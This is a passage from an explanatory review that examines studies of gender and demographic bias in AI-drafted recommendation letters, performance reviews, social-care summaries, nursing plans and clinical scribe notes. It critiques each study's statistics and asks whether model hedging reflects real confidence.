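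Three classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, labeled each sentence as formal or not, positive or not, and agentic or not. The agency classifier learned from examples that ChatGPT had written, so it may partly reflect ChatGPT's own idea of what agentic language is. Wan and colleagues then calculated the percentage of each kind of sentence in every letter and compared men's letters with women's using

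$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}_f}{\sqrt{s_m^2/n_m + s_f^2/n_f}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average percentage, *s* the standard deviation and *n* the number of letters for each gender.

They call this a measure of bias, but it is a t-statistic, which shows how confidently one can rule out chance. It grows with the number of letters, so four times as many letters with the same averages and spread would double it. An effect size such as Cohen's *d*, the difference in averages divided by the typical spread, doesn't grow in this way. When the two groups are equally large, *d* is approximately $2t/\sqrt{N}$, where *N* is the total number of letters. Applying that formula to the published results gives:

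| Type of sentence | ChatGPT *t* | ChatGPT *d* | Alpaca *t* | Alpaca *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 1.48 | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.09 |
| Positive | 5.93 | 0.15 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| Agentic | 10.47 | 0.27 | 8.42 | 0.26 |

The *t* of 10.47 corresponds to a *d* of only 0.27. This is about the size of the gap in doubt raisers that Madera and colleagues found in human letters, but agency is a different trait, so the similarity is a coincidence. Wan and colleagues report that men scored significantly higher on all three measures in both models, but the differences in ChatGPT's formality and Alpaca's positivity each had a *p*-value of 0.07, which is significant only under a lenient cutoff.

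The gap in positivity between ChatGPT's letters for men and women is the best evidence in this study that the women's letters were less warm. But a sentence that isn't positive may be neutral, such as one stating where the candidate trained.

Wan and colleagues also print hand-picked pairs of passages to illustrate agency. In one pair, ChatGPT praised a woman's kindness, while for a man with the same biography it wrote "I have no doubt that his experience" would help him thrive in any kitchen. "I have no doubt" is a booster, so this pair illustrates how letters could express unequal certainty without hedging. But one selected example can't show how often this happened, and Wan and colleagues didn't count boosters.

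The paper also lists the ten nouns and ten adjectives most typical of each gender. ChatGPT's lists included "expert" and "integrity" for men and "beauty", "delight" and "warm" for women. In a further test, the listed words from both models fitted gender stereotypes. Yet the lists don't support the idea that women's letters lack superlatives. Alpaca's adjectives for women included "impeccable", "illustrious" and "remarkable", while those for men included "reliable", "dependable" and "punctual", a classic example of faint praise. I wouldn't make much of either list, though, because ranking words by odds ratio favors rare ones, and the same lists contain "orange" and "weekly".

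### Bias in what the model invents

Wan and colleagues separately examined what ChatGPT and Alpaca had added to the biographies. They used a program that tests whether one text follows from another, and counted each sentence of a letter as invented if it didn't follow from the whole biography. In these invented sentences, ChatGPT wrote that one woman had an "easygoing nature" and one man had "natural talent".

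As well as false facts, the program would count most of a referee's opinions as invented, because a biography can't imply that its subject is "a joy to work with". That makes the sentences it flags particularly relevant to certainty, since hedges and boosters usually appear in a letter's opinions and predictions.

Wan and colleagues concluded that the sentences models invent amplify gender bias. They compared each model's invented sentences with its full letters for the same gender. ChatGPT's invented sentences were more formal and more positive for men, and less agentic for women. Alpaca's were more positive for men, and less formal and less agentic for women.

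The tests don't establish that conclusion because they were one-sided. For men, they checked only whether invented sentences scored higher than the full letters, and for women, only whether they scored lower. All the remaining p-values were 0.99 or 1.00, which in a one-sided test means that the difference was strongly in the opposite direction. ChatGPT's invented sentences about women were therefore also more formal and more positive than the full letters, and those about men were also less agentic. In both models, invented sentences differed from the full letters in the same direction for men and women on every measure.

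A simpler explanation is that invented sentences differ in style from factual ones, whoever the candidate is. To show that invention widens the gap between men and women, Wan and colleagues would have needed to compare the size of the shift for each. Their experiment doesn't show that a model falls back on stereotypes when it has few facts, though that remains plausible.

### Tentative words in 1,400 ChatGPT letters

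Kaplan's study came closer to measuring doubt. In the early summer of 2023, the research assistants requested letters for 100 historically male and 100 historically female American names, one per name for each of six prompts. Three prompts were short requests for a letter for a research position, an early career award or a "kind colleague" award, and the other three were longer versions. A final 200 letters were for the early career award, 100 for James and 100 for Mary.

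A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) calculated the share of words in each letter that belonged to various lists. Kaplan treated three of the lists as signs of doubt: tentative words, negations such as "not", and words about risk. Kaplan registered predictions that award letters for women would contain more of all three than those for men.

The significant results Kaplan describes for tentative words and negations were in the opposite direction. Letters for women contained fewer tentative words than letters for men on the longer versions of both award prompts, and fewer negations on both research-position prompts and the short "kind colleague" prompt.

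The abstract alone gives a different impression because it reports more "communal or doubt-raising language" for women on four of the six prompts. That category combines communal words with words that a university guide advises referees to avoid, such as "hardworking" and "helpful", so it isn't a count of hedges. Calling a scientist hardworking can be faint praise if the letter offers no evidence of talent, but a word count can't detect whether that evidence is missing.

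Women's letters contained less agentic language than men's on the short award prompts but more on the long ones. On the long prompts they also contained more words that the guide recommends, such as "successful" and "intellectual". A slightly different request could reverse the result, which is a good reason not to generalize from any one prompt.

One of the most consistent differences was in "clout", a score meant to capture a confident, authoritative style. Letters for women scored higher on five of the six prompts. Kaplan suggests that this may reflect a paternalistic tone toward women. A more mundane explanation is that the formula adds points for social words and subtracts them for negations, so a letter that mentions colleagues and friends often will score highly even if its wording is no more certain.

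The choice of name also mattered. On the early career prompt, the 100 women's names received less agentic language than the 100 men's names, but Mary received more than James. Testing only Mary and James would have led to the opposite conclusion about women and men.

### A direct test on a 2025 model

Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, tested a newer model, ChatGPT-5.0, in October 2025. They wrote 30 descriptions of a referee's relationship with an applicant for training in orthopedic surgery. With memory switched off, they gave the model each description twice, once about Hannah and once about Eric, which produced 30 counterfactual pairs of letters of about 300 words each. They then repeated the experiment with every applicant named Alex, changing only the pronouns.

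They also used LIWC, and four of its word lists are especially relevant here. The "recommended" row covers words such as "outstanding" and "skilled".

| Share of words | Eric | Hannah | *p* | Alex (he) | Alex (she) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative | 0.93% | 0.87% | 0.66 | 1.08% | 1.16% | 0.58 |
| Negations | 0.41% | 0.50% | 0.36 | 0.35% | 0.46% | 0.21 |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.17% | 4.67% | 0.045 | 4.35% | 4.32% | 0.90 |
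| Recommended | 1.69% | 1.62% | 0.55 | 1.48% | 1.67% | 0.12 |

Hannah's letters contained about 0.55 fewer tentative words per 1,000 than Eric's, or one fewer in every six letters. With Alex, the small difference was in the opposite direction. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance, and the recommended words provide no evidence that women's letters lacked strong praise.

The extra auxiliary verbs in Hannah's letters may well be a fluke. Mao and colleagues suggest they might amount to hedging, since the list of auxiliary verbs includes words like "could". But the list also includes "is", "has" and "did", which appear in the most confident sentences, and the difference vanished when everyone was called Alex. The researchers compared about 30 measures in each experiment, not counting the explicitly male and female words that served as a check. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two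 of those comparisons would look significant by chance. They found three significant differences in the first experiment and one in the second, and none of the four would remain significant after a strict correction for 30 tests.

The study still can't rule out a modest gap. The 95% confidence interval, estimated from the p-value, runs from about 3 fewer to 2 more tentative words per 1,000 in Hannah's letters than in Eric's. The upper end would mean about a fifth more tentative language for Hannah. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.53 standard deviations or larger, nearly twice the gap in doubt raisers that Madera and colleagues found in human letters. Kaplan's results for Mary and James also show that one pair of names may not represent women and men in general.

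The list of tentative words is also a rough measure of doubt. It includes "almost" and "hoping", but a referee who writes "I am hoping you will admit her" is not questioning her ability. About 1% of the words in these drafts match the list, or roughly three per letter, but we don't know how many of those express doubt about the applicant.

These two studies appear to be the only published ones that test whether tentative wording in AI-written letters differs by group. Both use ChatGPT and cover only gender. No published study seems to have counted all four types of doubt raiser in AI-written letters, compared hedging by race, or tested a model released in 2026. Researchers could run the doubt-raiser list from Rana and colleagues on AI-written letters, but the list matched very little even in letters written by people.

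Other recent work measures different things. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) benchmarks agentic language by race and gender, and *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) concerns wording that reveals an applicant's gender. *Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that ChatGPT's letters for fictional students varied with details as small as a last name, but it gives no figures and doesn't mention doubt. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) found a small gap in agency, 0.019 on its scale, in model-written career essays when the instructions didn't mention gender stereotypes. The model tended to use agentic, stereotypically male language for everyone.

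### What a hedge in a draft reflects

Research on how models use hedges gives little reason to treat a model's "might" as information about the evidence, as a reader could if a careful referee had written it.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question repeatedly. If few of the other answers contradicted the sentence, they counted the model's confidence as high. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a given hedge, such as "I think". This method didn't penalize a model for using "perhaps" differently from people, as long as it used the word consistently.

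The models used hedges fairly consistently within one set of questions. On new questions of the same kind, GPT-5's confidence differed from the average for the hedge it used by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set of questions, the difference rose to 0.26, so the same phrase could go with quite different levels of confidence depending on the task.

Most models ranked hedges in a similar order across tasks, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 when Liu and Cohan included sentences without a hedge, and 0.27 when they left them out. A reader can learn something from whether such a model hedges, but much less from whether it writes "perhaps" or "probably".

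Terranova and colleagues compared ways of measuring a model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. The probabilities that the models assigned to the possible answers were the best calibrated, followed by their hedged wording and then the percentages they stated. Training to follow instructions made the probabilities less well calibrated but the wording better calibrated, so it is too simple to blame that training for every misleading hedge.

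Models can also hedge out of habit. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 essays by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 150 essays by people. He distinguished genuine markers of uncertainty, which rest on identifiable evidence, from "performed hesitancy", which only sounds uncertain. The models' essays contained about 11 markers of performed hesitancy per 100 sentences, compared with 6 in the essays by people. The models used genuine markers at a rate between those of expert and non-expert writers.

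The prompt told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this reduced the performed hesitancy, but it could just as easily have produced some of it. A language model also did the labeling, without a full check against human judgments, and genuine doubt is hard to tell from performed doubt.

These findings are compatible with the claim that training rewards confidence if models adjust their hedging to the kind of text they are writing, hedging more in a thoughtful essay and less in a recommendation. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) provides some support for this. It gave models different social roles, and a model playing a citizen who answers a monarch almost always expressed uncertainty. The subject area also changed which expressions of uncertainty the models used. If a role can change how much a model hedges, a candidate's name might do so too, but there is little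 evidence from letters about the effect of names.

All of this research used essays or questions with known answers. A letter is harder because the model has no information about the candidate beyond the request. If a referee asked for ten drafts from the same notes, a fact in the notes, such as four published papers, would probably appear in most of them, while an invented "infectious enthusiasm" might appear in only one or two. A draft whose wording matched the evidence would state the papers plainly and qualify the enthusiasm or leave it out. But ChatGPT, given only Nicholas's name and the award, stated as fact that he had made groundbreaking discoveries.

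## Performance reviews drafted from a manager's notes

Research on human evaluators suggests that women may receive inflated praise instead of useful criticism. ScienceBlog's *Study Finds Fear of Appearing Prejudiced May Lead to Inflated Feedback* describes studies led by Leah Sheppard of Washington State University and published in the *Journal of Business and Psychology*. In one, 486 people gave feedback on a hypothetical employee, first with no gender stated and later with a gendered name. Those who felt more outside pressure not to seem prejudiced also reported a stronger wish to protect women from harm. Evaluators with a stronger wish to protect women, both men and women, tended to give more positive feedback to women than to the employee of unstated gender.

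Sheppard's team also examined three years of album reviews in *Rolling Stone*. Among albums with the same star rating, women's albums received more positive write-ups. Critics may have softened what they wrote about women, or they may have given women fewer stars for albums they liked just as much. Either way, evaluations with the same score can be worded differently for different groups.

Praise can also be too vague to act on. *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2024) summarizes work by Correll and Simard, who found that women were less likely than men to receive specific advice on improving and got vague praise instead. Huang adds that doubt raisers are more common in reviews of women, but gives no figures, and some of the evidence Huang summarizes comes from reference letters.

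The largest datasets belong to Textio, which sells software for writing feedback and so has a commercial interest in showing that managers write it badly. Textio's *ChatGPT writes performance feedback* (2023) cites the company's analysis of feedback to more than 25,000 people, in which managers more often described men as "ambitious" and women as "collaborative". It also reports that Black and Hispanic workers receive 2.5 times more feedback they can't act on than White and Asian workers do.

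Textio's *Language Bias in Performance Feedback 2024* (2024) reports that the best performers get the least useful feedback, and that high-performing women fare worst. Its headline figure that women are "negatively stereotyped up to 7x more often than men" is based on feedback that employees internalized, so it reflects what people took to heart as well as what managers wrote. Neither summary of the report explains how Textio judged the quality of feedback or whether it compared people with similar jobs and records.

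### Drafts that change with the employee's gender

No published study seems to have compared hedging in AI-drafted performance reviews of men and women. Huang's experiment on teacher evaluations is one of the closest studies. Huang asked GPT-4 for short evaluations of a university teacher from a student's point of view, giving only a name (Mary Woods or John Woods), a gender and one of six subjects. GPT-4 wrote 30 evaluations for each combination, 360 in all.

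For each subject, Huang listed the ten adjectives most strongly associated with each gender. The women's lists contained more words about approachability and support, while the men's contained more about being entertaining, such as "intriguing". Words for excellence were balanced, so the lists show no sign that GPT-4 used them more for men.

Much of the difference could be chance, though, because each subject had only 30 evaluations per gender. This kind of ranking produces two different lists even when gender has no effect, and the gender associated with some words of praise varied by subject. "Remarkable," for example, was typical of men in computer science but of women in economics and psychology.

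Huang also found that the women's adjectives were more positive, with a p-value of 0.038. That test compared twelve numbers, one for each gender in each subject, and covered only the adjectives on the lists, so it can't show that the women's evaluations as a whole were warmer.

Huang then read the 23 engineering sentences that contained "admirable" or "available". Only one was critical, suggesting that a woman's course materials "could be made available a bit earlier". A program would count "could" as a hedge in a text about a woman, but here it softens a criticism and casts no doubt on her ability. Performance reviews usually contain both praise and criticism, so a single count of hedges mixes those that weaken praise with those that soften criticism, which have opposite effects on how the employee looks.

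AI feedback on student essays raises a similar difficulty. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, 2025) tested six models on 600 essays. They either swapped gendered words in the essay, such as "he" and "she", or told the model the student's gender. In all six models, the feedback changed more when male words became female than when female words became male. Only the GPT and Llama models responded to the student's stated gender.

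Du and colleagues found the feedback more controlling when cues indicated that the student was female, and more supportive of the student's own choices when they indicated that the student was male. Supportive advice often contains hedges, as in "you might consider a stronger ending", so in such feedback the group that receives more hedges could be getting the more respectful treatment.

Textio's 2023 test of ChatGPT is now mainly of historical interest. It used 150 prompts, including some that differed only in a pronoun, such as a request to review an engineer who works well with "his" or "her" teammates. The output was substantially the same more than 80% of the time, but reviews of women were about 15% longer, usually because they contained extra criticism, the opposite of inflated praise. However, Textio published selected examples without a statistical test.

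### Drafts that change with the manager's wording

The wording of a manager's notes may affect the draft more than the employee's gender does. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used 300 résumés, varying the name, title and pronouns at the top independently of descriptive words such as "empathetic" or "decisive". Four older models, including GPT-4o-mini, then wrote a short hiring recommendation for each version.

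The name and pronouns had little detectable effect on the share of adjectives about warmth or agency. Only one of 16 comparisons was significant after correction, and it showed slightly less agentic language for men. The descriptive wording had a much larger effect. When the model Mistral played an ordinary recruiter, stereotypically male descriptions reduced the share of warm adjectives by 5.3 percentage points compared with stereotypically female ones. After Keita and colleagues removed the adjectives they had planted in the résumés, the difference was still 2.1 points. Most of the effect therefore came from Mistral repeating the planted adjectives, but those adjectives also seem to have influenced the rest of the text.

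Keita and colleagues didn't measure hedges, so it is unknown whether a phrase such as "seems to be coping" in a manager's notes would carry over in the same way.

The style of the manager's request can matter too. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) used GPT-4 to rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style had more of the features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as hedges, tag questions like "isn't it?", "we" in place of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". The other was more direct. One direct request was to compose an email about a mid-year review, and its counterpart began "Let's compose an email together".

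Four models, all now old, answered both versions. In emails and job applications, responses to the style associated with women generally used shorter words, and GPT-4's were also less formal. According to the paper's abstract, these responses were shorter overall, but the word count differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails.

Hesitant requests, written in the style associated with women, led GPT-4 to produce plainer documents but not detectably more hesitant ones. Van Koevering and Field gave the responses a "clout" score by comparing the number of confident words with the number of tentative ones. The scores were slightly higher after these requests, but none of the differences was significant.

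Even the effect on plainness may be smaller in ordinary use. Human raters gave the rewrites in the style associated with women 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the direct ones, so the models may have been responding partly to odd phrasing. Wording a request with "let's" also invites a conversational reply. One response offered to help and suggested a basic structure before giving the email. Scoring that opening with the email would make the response look less formal even if the email were no different.

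This gap depends on who writes the prompt, not on who is under review. Van Koevering and Field didn't test performance reviews, but if the effect extends to them, a manager who writes tentatively would get plainer drafts about everyone on the team, including men. The writer's stated gender seems to matter much less than their style. When Van Koevering and Field told the model to sign off with a typically male or female name, the choice made almost no difference. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that identity cues in users' writing also changed models' answers in five fields, including medicine and salary advice.

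Employees could still receive unequal reviews if women work more often than men for managers who write less directly. GPT-4's emails scored about 60 for formality after less direct requests and 63 after direct ones. If reviews followed the same pattern, and 70% of women but only 30% of men worked for the less direct managers, women's reviews would average 60.9 and men's 62.1, even though no manager had treated women and men differently. An auditor who changed only the employee's name would miss this gap, and would have to vary the manager's style as well.

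### Models that favor women and minority candidates

A model may also favor one group no matter who writes the prompt. In many hiring experiments, models have rated women and people of color above otherwise identical White men. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) made eight versions of each of 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, changing the name, pronouns and other signs of race and gender. The eight models they tested rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones.

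Newer models can show the same leaning when the prompt states a person's race and gender outright. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to score fictional applicants from 0 to 100. In the hiring test, White men without degrees averaged 92.7, the lowest of eight groups, and Black women with degrees scored 3.7 points higher. A degree added 2.1 points on average, more than half of that gap, while being Black added 1.1 and being a woman added 0.4. A Black woman would therefore score about 1.5 points higher than a White man with the same education.

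The leaning seems to come largely from the training done after a model's initial learning from text. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) found that models with this later training chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten pairs of models with and without the later training, that training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. An employer can't assume that a model that favors women also favors every other disadvantaged group.

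Models can favor women outside hiring as well. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users judge who is at fault, rewrote each with every combination of genders, and asked four models whether the poster was to blame. Changing one person's gender altered between 5.2% and 19.1% of verdicts, depending on the model, and 64% to 73% of the altered verdicts favored women. Some verdicts would change by chance even if a model judged the same post twice, but those changes should favor women and men equally. Subtracting the changes that favored men from those that favored women leaves a net shift in 1.7% to 5.2% of comparisons.

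The gender of the other person in the conflict mattered most. Making the poster a woman cut the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, while making the other person a woman multiplied them by 2.7 to 9.2. This could affect performance reviews, because managers' notes often mention disputes. Although this hasn't been tested, a model given the note "argued with a colleague about the schedule" might blame the employee more firmly if the colleague was a woman.

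Not every model leans this way. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found a preference for women in ten of twelve newer models, ranging from 0.18 to 5.8 percentage points, but none in GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on applications that differed only in the name. None of its 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage was statistically significant after correction. Black applicants' ratings were about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, which may reflect a small real advantage or chance.

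The name-only test is probably the better guide to performance reviews, because a manager's notes normally contain a name and pronouns but no statement that the employee is White. Any leaning in such drafts is likely to be small for recent models.

### Why a higher rating doesn't settle the wording

A model that scores women higher may still describe them in less certain language. Gaebler and colleagues had their models summarize each applicant in prose before giving a score, but their main analysis used only the overall score. Chupilkin asked only for a number.

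A model that favors women in one output may still disfavor them in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that older models such as GPT-3.5 generally rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, yet most recommended paying them less. Keita and colleagues also found that all five models estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men across the full set of 2,484 résumés. When only the name, title and pronouns differed, three of the four models still suggested higher pay for men when playing an ordinary recruiter, even though the change had little detectable effect on the adjectives in their recommendations. So wording could also differ by gender even when scores are equal.

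A model might also favor women by avoiding criticism of them, without praising them more confidently. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models on general claims about male and female managers. The models rejected the claim that men are better managers more strongly than they endorsed the claim that women are. These claims were about groups, but a model that showed the same pattern in performance reviews might leave out a woman's faults while remaining vague about her strengths.

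A manager might write identical notes about two employees, Maria and Daniel, recording that each missed two deadlines and persuaded three clients to renew their contracts. From those notes, an AI might write that Maria "brings a warm presence to client relationships and continues to grow in time management", but that Daniel "secured three renewals but missed two deadlines, and should agree on delivery dates earlier". Neither draft contains a hedge, and Maria's would probably score higher on a test of positive tone.

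Daniel's review is still more useful to him than Maria's is to her. He knows what to fix, and a promotion panel can see what he achieved. Maria may not realize that her deadlines are a problem until she is denied a raise over them, and the panel will not learn about her three renewals. Discussing inflated feedback from people, Sheppard warned that women who don't get honest feedback are "only going to fall further behind". The warning applies equally to a draft like Maria's.

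## Care summaries and clinical notes drafted from records and recordings

In health and social care, models summarize long files and turn recorded visits into notes. Doubt about what a person says can enter these two kinds of text in different ways. If a social worker wrote that a man "claims he can't climb the stairs", a model summarizing the file can copy "claims", soften it to "says", drop it and write that he can't climb the stairs, or leave out the stairs altogether. An ambient scribe, which drafts notes from a recorded visit, has no earlier wording to copy, so it has to choose the verb, and it may also transcribe the patient's words incorrectly.

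### A test on London care records

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested summaries of real files from a London local authority, whose social workers write a short portrait of each person when assessing their care needs. Rickman took portraits of 200 to 500 words and left out any that would make no sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Meta's Llama 3 then corrected the spelling and wrote a copy of each portrait with the gender swapped. Rickman kept a pair only if both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, ignoring words like "man" and "woman". That left 617 people (361 women and 256 men) with an average age of 82.5.

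Four models summarized both versions of every portrait at six length settings: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and Meta's BART and Google's T5, both from 2019. This produced 617 × 2 × 6 × 4 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 counterfactual pairs. LSE's announcement of the study, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), mentions 29,616 pairs, but that is the number of individual summaries.

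Rickman first measured sentiment, or how positive the wording was. One of the three sentiment programs considered gave different scores to the original portraits when only the gender changed, so Rickman dropped it. Of the other two, SiEBERT labels each sentence positive or negative, and Regard gives a score from 0 to 1. Rickman analyzed the scores with a mixed-effects model, which allows for the fact that some portraits are gloomier than others. In simplified form,

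$$S_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M_j + \beta_2\,\text{male}_j + \beta_3\,(M_j \times \text{male}_j) + \beta_4 L_j + u_{iM} + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the score of summary *j* of portrait *i*, *M* is the language model, *L* is the length limit, $u_{iM}$ is the portrait's own effect on that model's scores, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. BART is the baseline, so $\beta_2$ is the gap between men's and women's summaries for BART, and $\beta_3$ is the amount to add for another model. On SiEBERT, $\beta_2$ was −0.0094 and Gemma's $\beta_3$ was −0.033, so Gemma's summaries of men scored about 0.042 lower than its summaries of women. That is roughly four fewer positive sentences in every hundred.

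The table gives women's scores minus men's. An asterisk marks a gap that chance could easily explain.

| Model | Regard | SiEBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.007 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3 | −0.002* | −0.006* |
| T5 | −0.005 | −0.010 |
| BART | −0.004* | 0.009 |

Only Gemma was more positive about women on both measures. Even its gap was modest, since going from the shortest length limit to no limit shifted the SiEBERT score by twice as much. The two programs' scores were also barely correlated (0.09), so they are weak evidence of what had changed in the text.

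Rickman counted terms in the summaries for physical health, mental health and physical appearance, along with subjective terms such as "rude". Gemma used 4.7% more physical-health terms for men than for women, about one extra term in every five or six summaries, and 8.1% more mental-health terms. Llama 3's counts were almost equal for men and women.

Some individual words differed far more. Rickman tested thousands of them, and accepted a difference only if it was significant both in the total counts, after correction for the number of tests, and in a regression that compared summaries of the same portrait. No word passed for Llama 3. These are some of the words that passed for Gemma:

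| Word | Women's summaries | Men's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| Describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| Despite | 753 | 478 |
| Ability | 445 | 306 |
| Require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| Able | 689 | 848 |
| Unable | 276 | 373 |
| Complex | 105 | 167 |
| Disabled | 1 | 18 |

The words "text" and "describe" come closest to certainty language. Gemma often opened a woman's summary with "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", but a man's with "Mr Smith has care needs." The woman's version attributes the needs to a document, much as an evidential would, while the man's states them as fact. In a summary of about 40 words, the longer opening also leaves less room for diagnoses, which may explain part of the gap in health terms.

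Gemma was more direct about men than about women, both in what they could do and in what they couldn't. It used "able" and "unable" more often for men, whereas for women it tended to write that a condition affected their "ability" to do something.

Rickman did not count hedges, and the word counts excluded very common words. Standard lists of such words often include "may" and "could", so the study could have missed a difference in hedging.

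### Mr Smith and Mrs Smith

Both summaries in one of Gemma's pairs began by describing an 84-year-old who lived alone. Gemma wrote that Mr Smith "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". It wrote of Mrs Smith, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

An official who reads the first summary learns that a man with trouble moving around is getting no help, which is a reason to act. The second summary gives no such reason, because it mentions a woman's "limitations" without naming any and then describes her as coping. Both summaries might be accurate, since a person can wash and dress alone and still have poor mobility. But only the man's includes the facts that support a request for care.

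Plain wording matters here because councils allocate care by need. In England, a person generally qualifies only if an illness or impairment leaves them unable to manage at least two everyday activities, such as washing or dressing, and this seriously affects their wellbeing. Whether someone is "unable" to do things is therefore part of what the official has to decide. Gemma wrote that a woman with dementia "requires assistance" where it had called the man "unable" to meet his needs at home. The wording used for the woman leaves more room to conclude that a little help from a neighbor would be enough.

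The missing details can also affect what help someone gets. In another pair, the man's summary describes him going to hospital after a fall and being treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentions only "subsequent health complications". Someone arranging her return home would not know from her summary to watch for confusion.

Gemma seems to have left facts out of the women's summaries rather than invented them for the men's. Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added a diagnosis that wasn't in the portrait. That check doesn't cover "complex", which is a judgment rather than a diagnosis.

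Not every difference put women at a disadvantage. Gemma called one man "a disabled individual" but called the woman "a wheelchair user", which is more specific and arguably more useful. Rickman chose these pairs as illustrations, so the totals are better evidence. The same pattern appeared in about 400 invented case notes, where Gemma again mentioned men's health more often and Llama 3 showed no significant difference.

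In the clearest example, BART kept a social worker's doubt about a woman's judgment but dropped the same doubt about a man's. It had summarized the same portrait twice, with only the gender changed. Both summaries noted that the person had repeatedly said they could manage without support, but only the woman's added that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". Across all of BART's summaries, "unwise" appeared 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that could be due to chance. Rickman points out that even one such sentence might influence a decision about a person's care.

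The study did not test whether officials would give Mrs Smith less care. Officials normally meet the person too, which should correct some false impressions, though Rickman doubts it would correct them all.

All four models are now obsolete, and no published study seems to have repeated the test on newer ones. The results also don't show how councils' own tools behave. LSE reports that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but that it is unclear which models. Gemma and Llama 3 performed differently despite being similar in size and age, so a council can't assume its tool is fair because another one passed.

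### Nursing plans written by GPT-4

*Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines GPT-4's nursing plans rather than summaries. Every request described the same scene, in which a nurse fails to get a drip into a heart patient's vein and the upset patient insults the nurse. Bai and colleagues varied the patient's sex, age, income, education, and urban or rural home, which gave 96 profiles. GPT-4 wrote 100 plans for each profile, or 9,600 in all, and two researchers recorded which of eight themes each plan covered.

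Plans for women were 10% less likely than plans for men to cover safety and risk management, and 14% more likely to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings. Plans for patients aged 65 or over were 33% more likely to cover pain and medication than those for the reference age group. Some of these differences may be sensible, because older patients often need different care. The gap between men and women in safety planning is harder to justify, because the behavior was identical. GPT-4 may have treated an angry man as more of a threat than an angry woman.

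Experienced cardiac nurses also rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5. They scored men's plans 0.34 points higher for safety, a fairly large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. But the plans didn't consistently favor better-off patients, since those for people on low incomes scored 0.33 points higher for completeness than those for people on middle incomes.

Bai and colleagues showed that a patient's group can change what GPT-4 recommends. They didn't measure hedges or evidentials, so their study doesn't show whether the group also changes how sure GPT-4 sounds. They used only one scene and did not vary race.

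*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) covers race in its review of 24 studies published before August 2024. In one study, GPT-3.5 invented patient histories and gave racially skewed diagnoses when it wrote medical reports. In another, the tone and subjectivity of its healthcare text did not differ significantly by race. Of the 24 studies, 22 found some kind of demographic bias, but Omar and colleagues warn that journals publish negative results less often.

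### How a scribe turns speech into a note

An ambient scribe transcribes the recording and identifies each speaker. A language model then turns the transcript into a note, usually with separate sections for the patient's account, examination findings, diagnosis and plan. The clinician edits and signs the note. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) examines this step by comparing drafts with final notes.

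An early mistake can carry through to the draft note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* gives the example of an AI scribe that attributes the clinician's question to the patient. "Any chest pain?" could then become a report of chest pain. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians describe similar mix-ups, including a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's.

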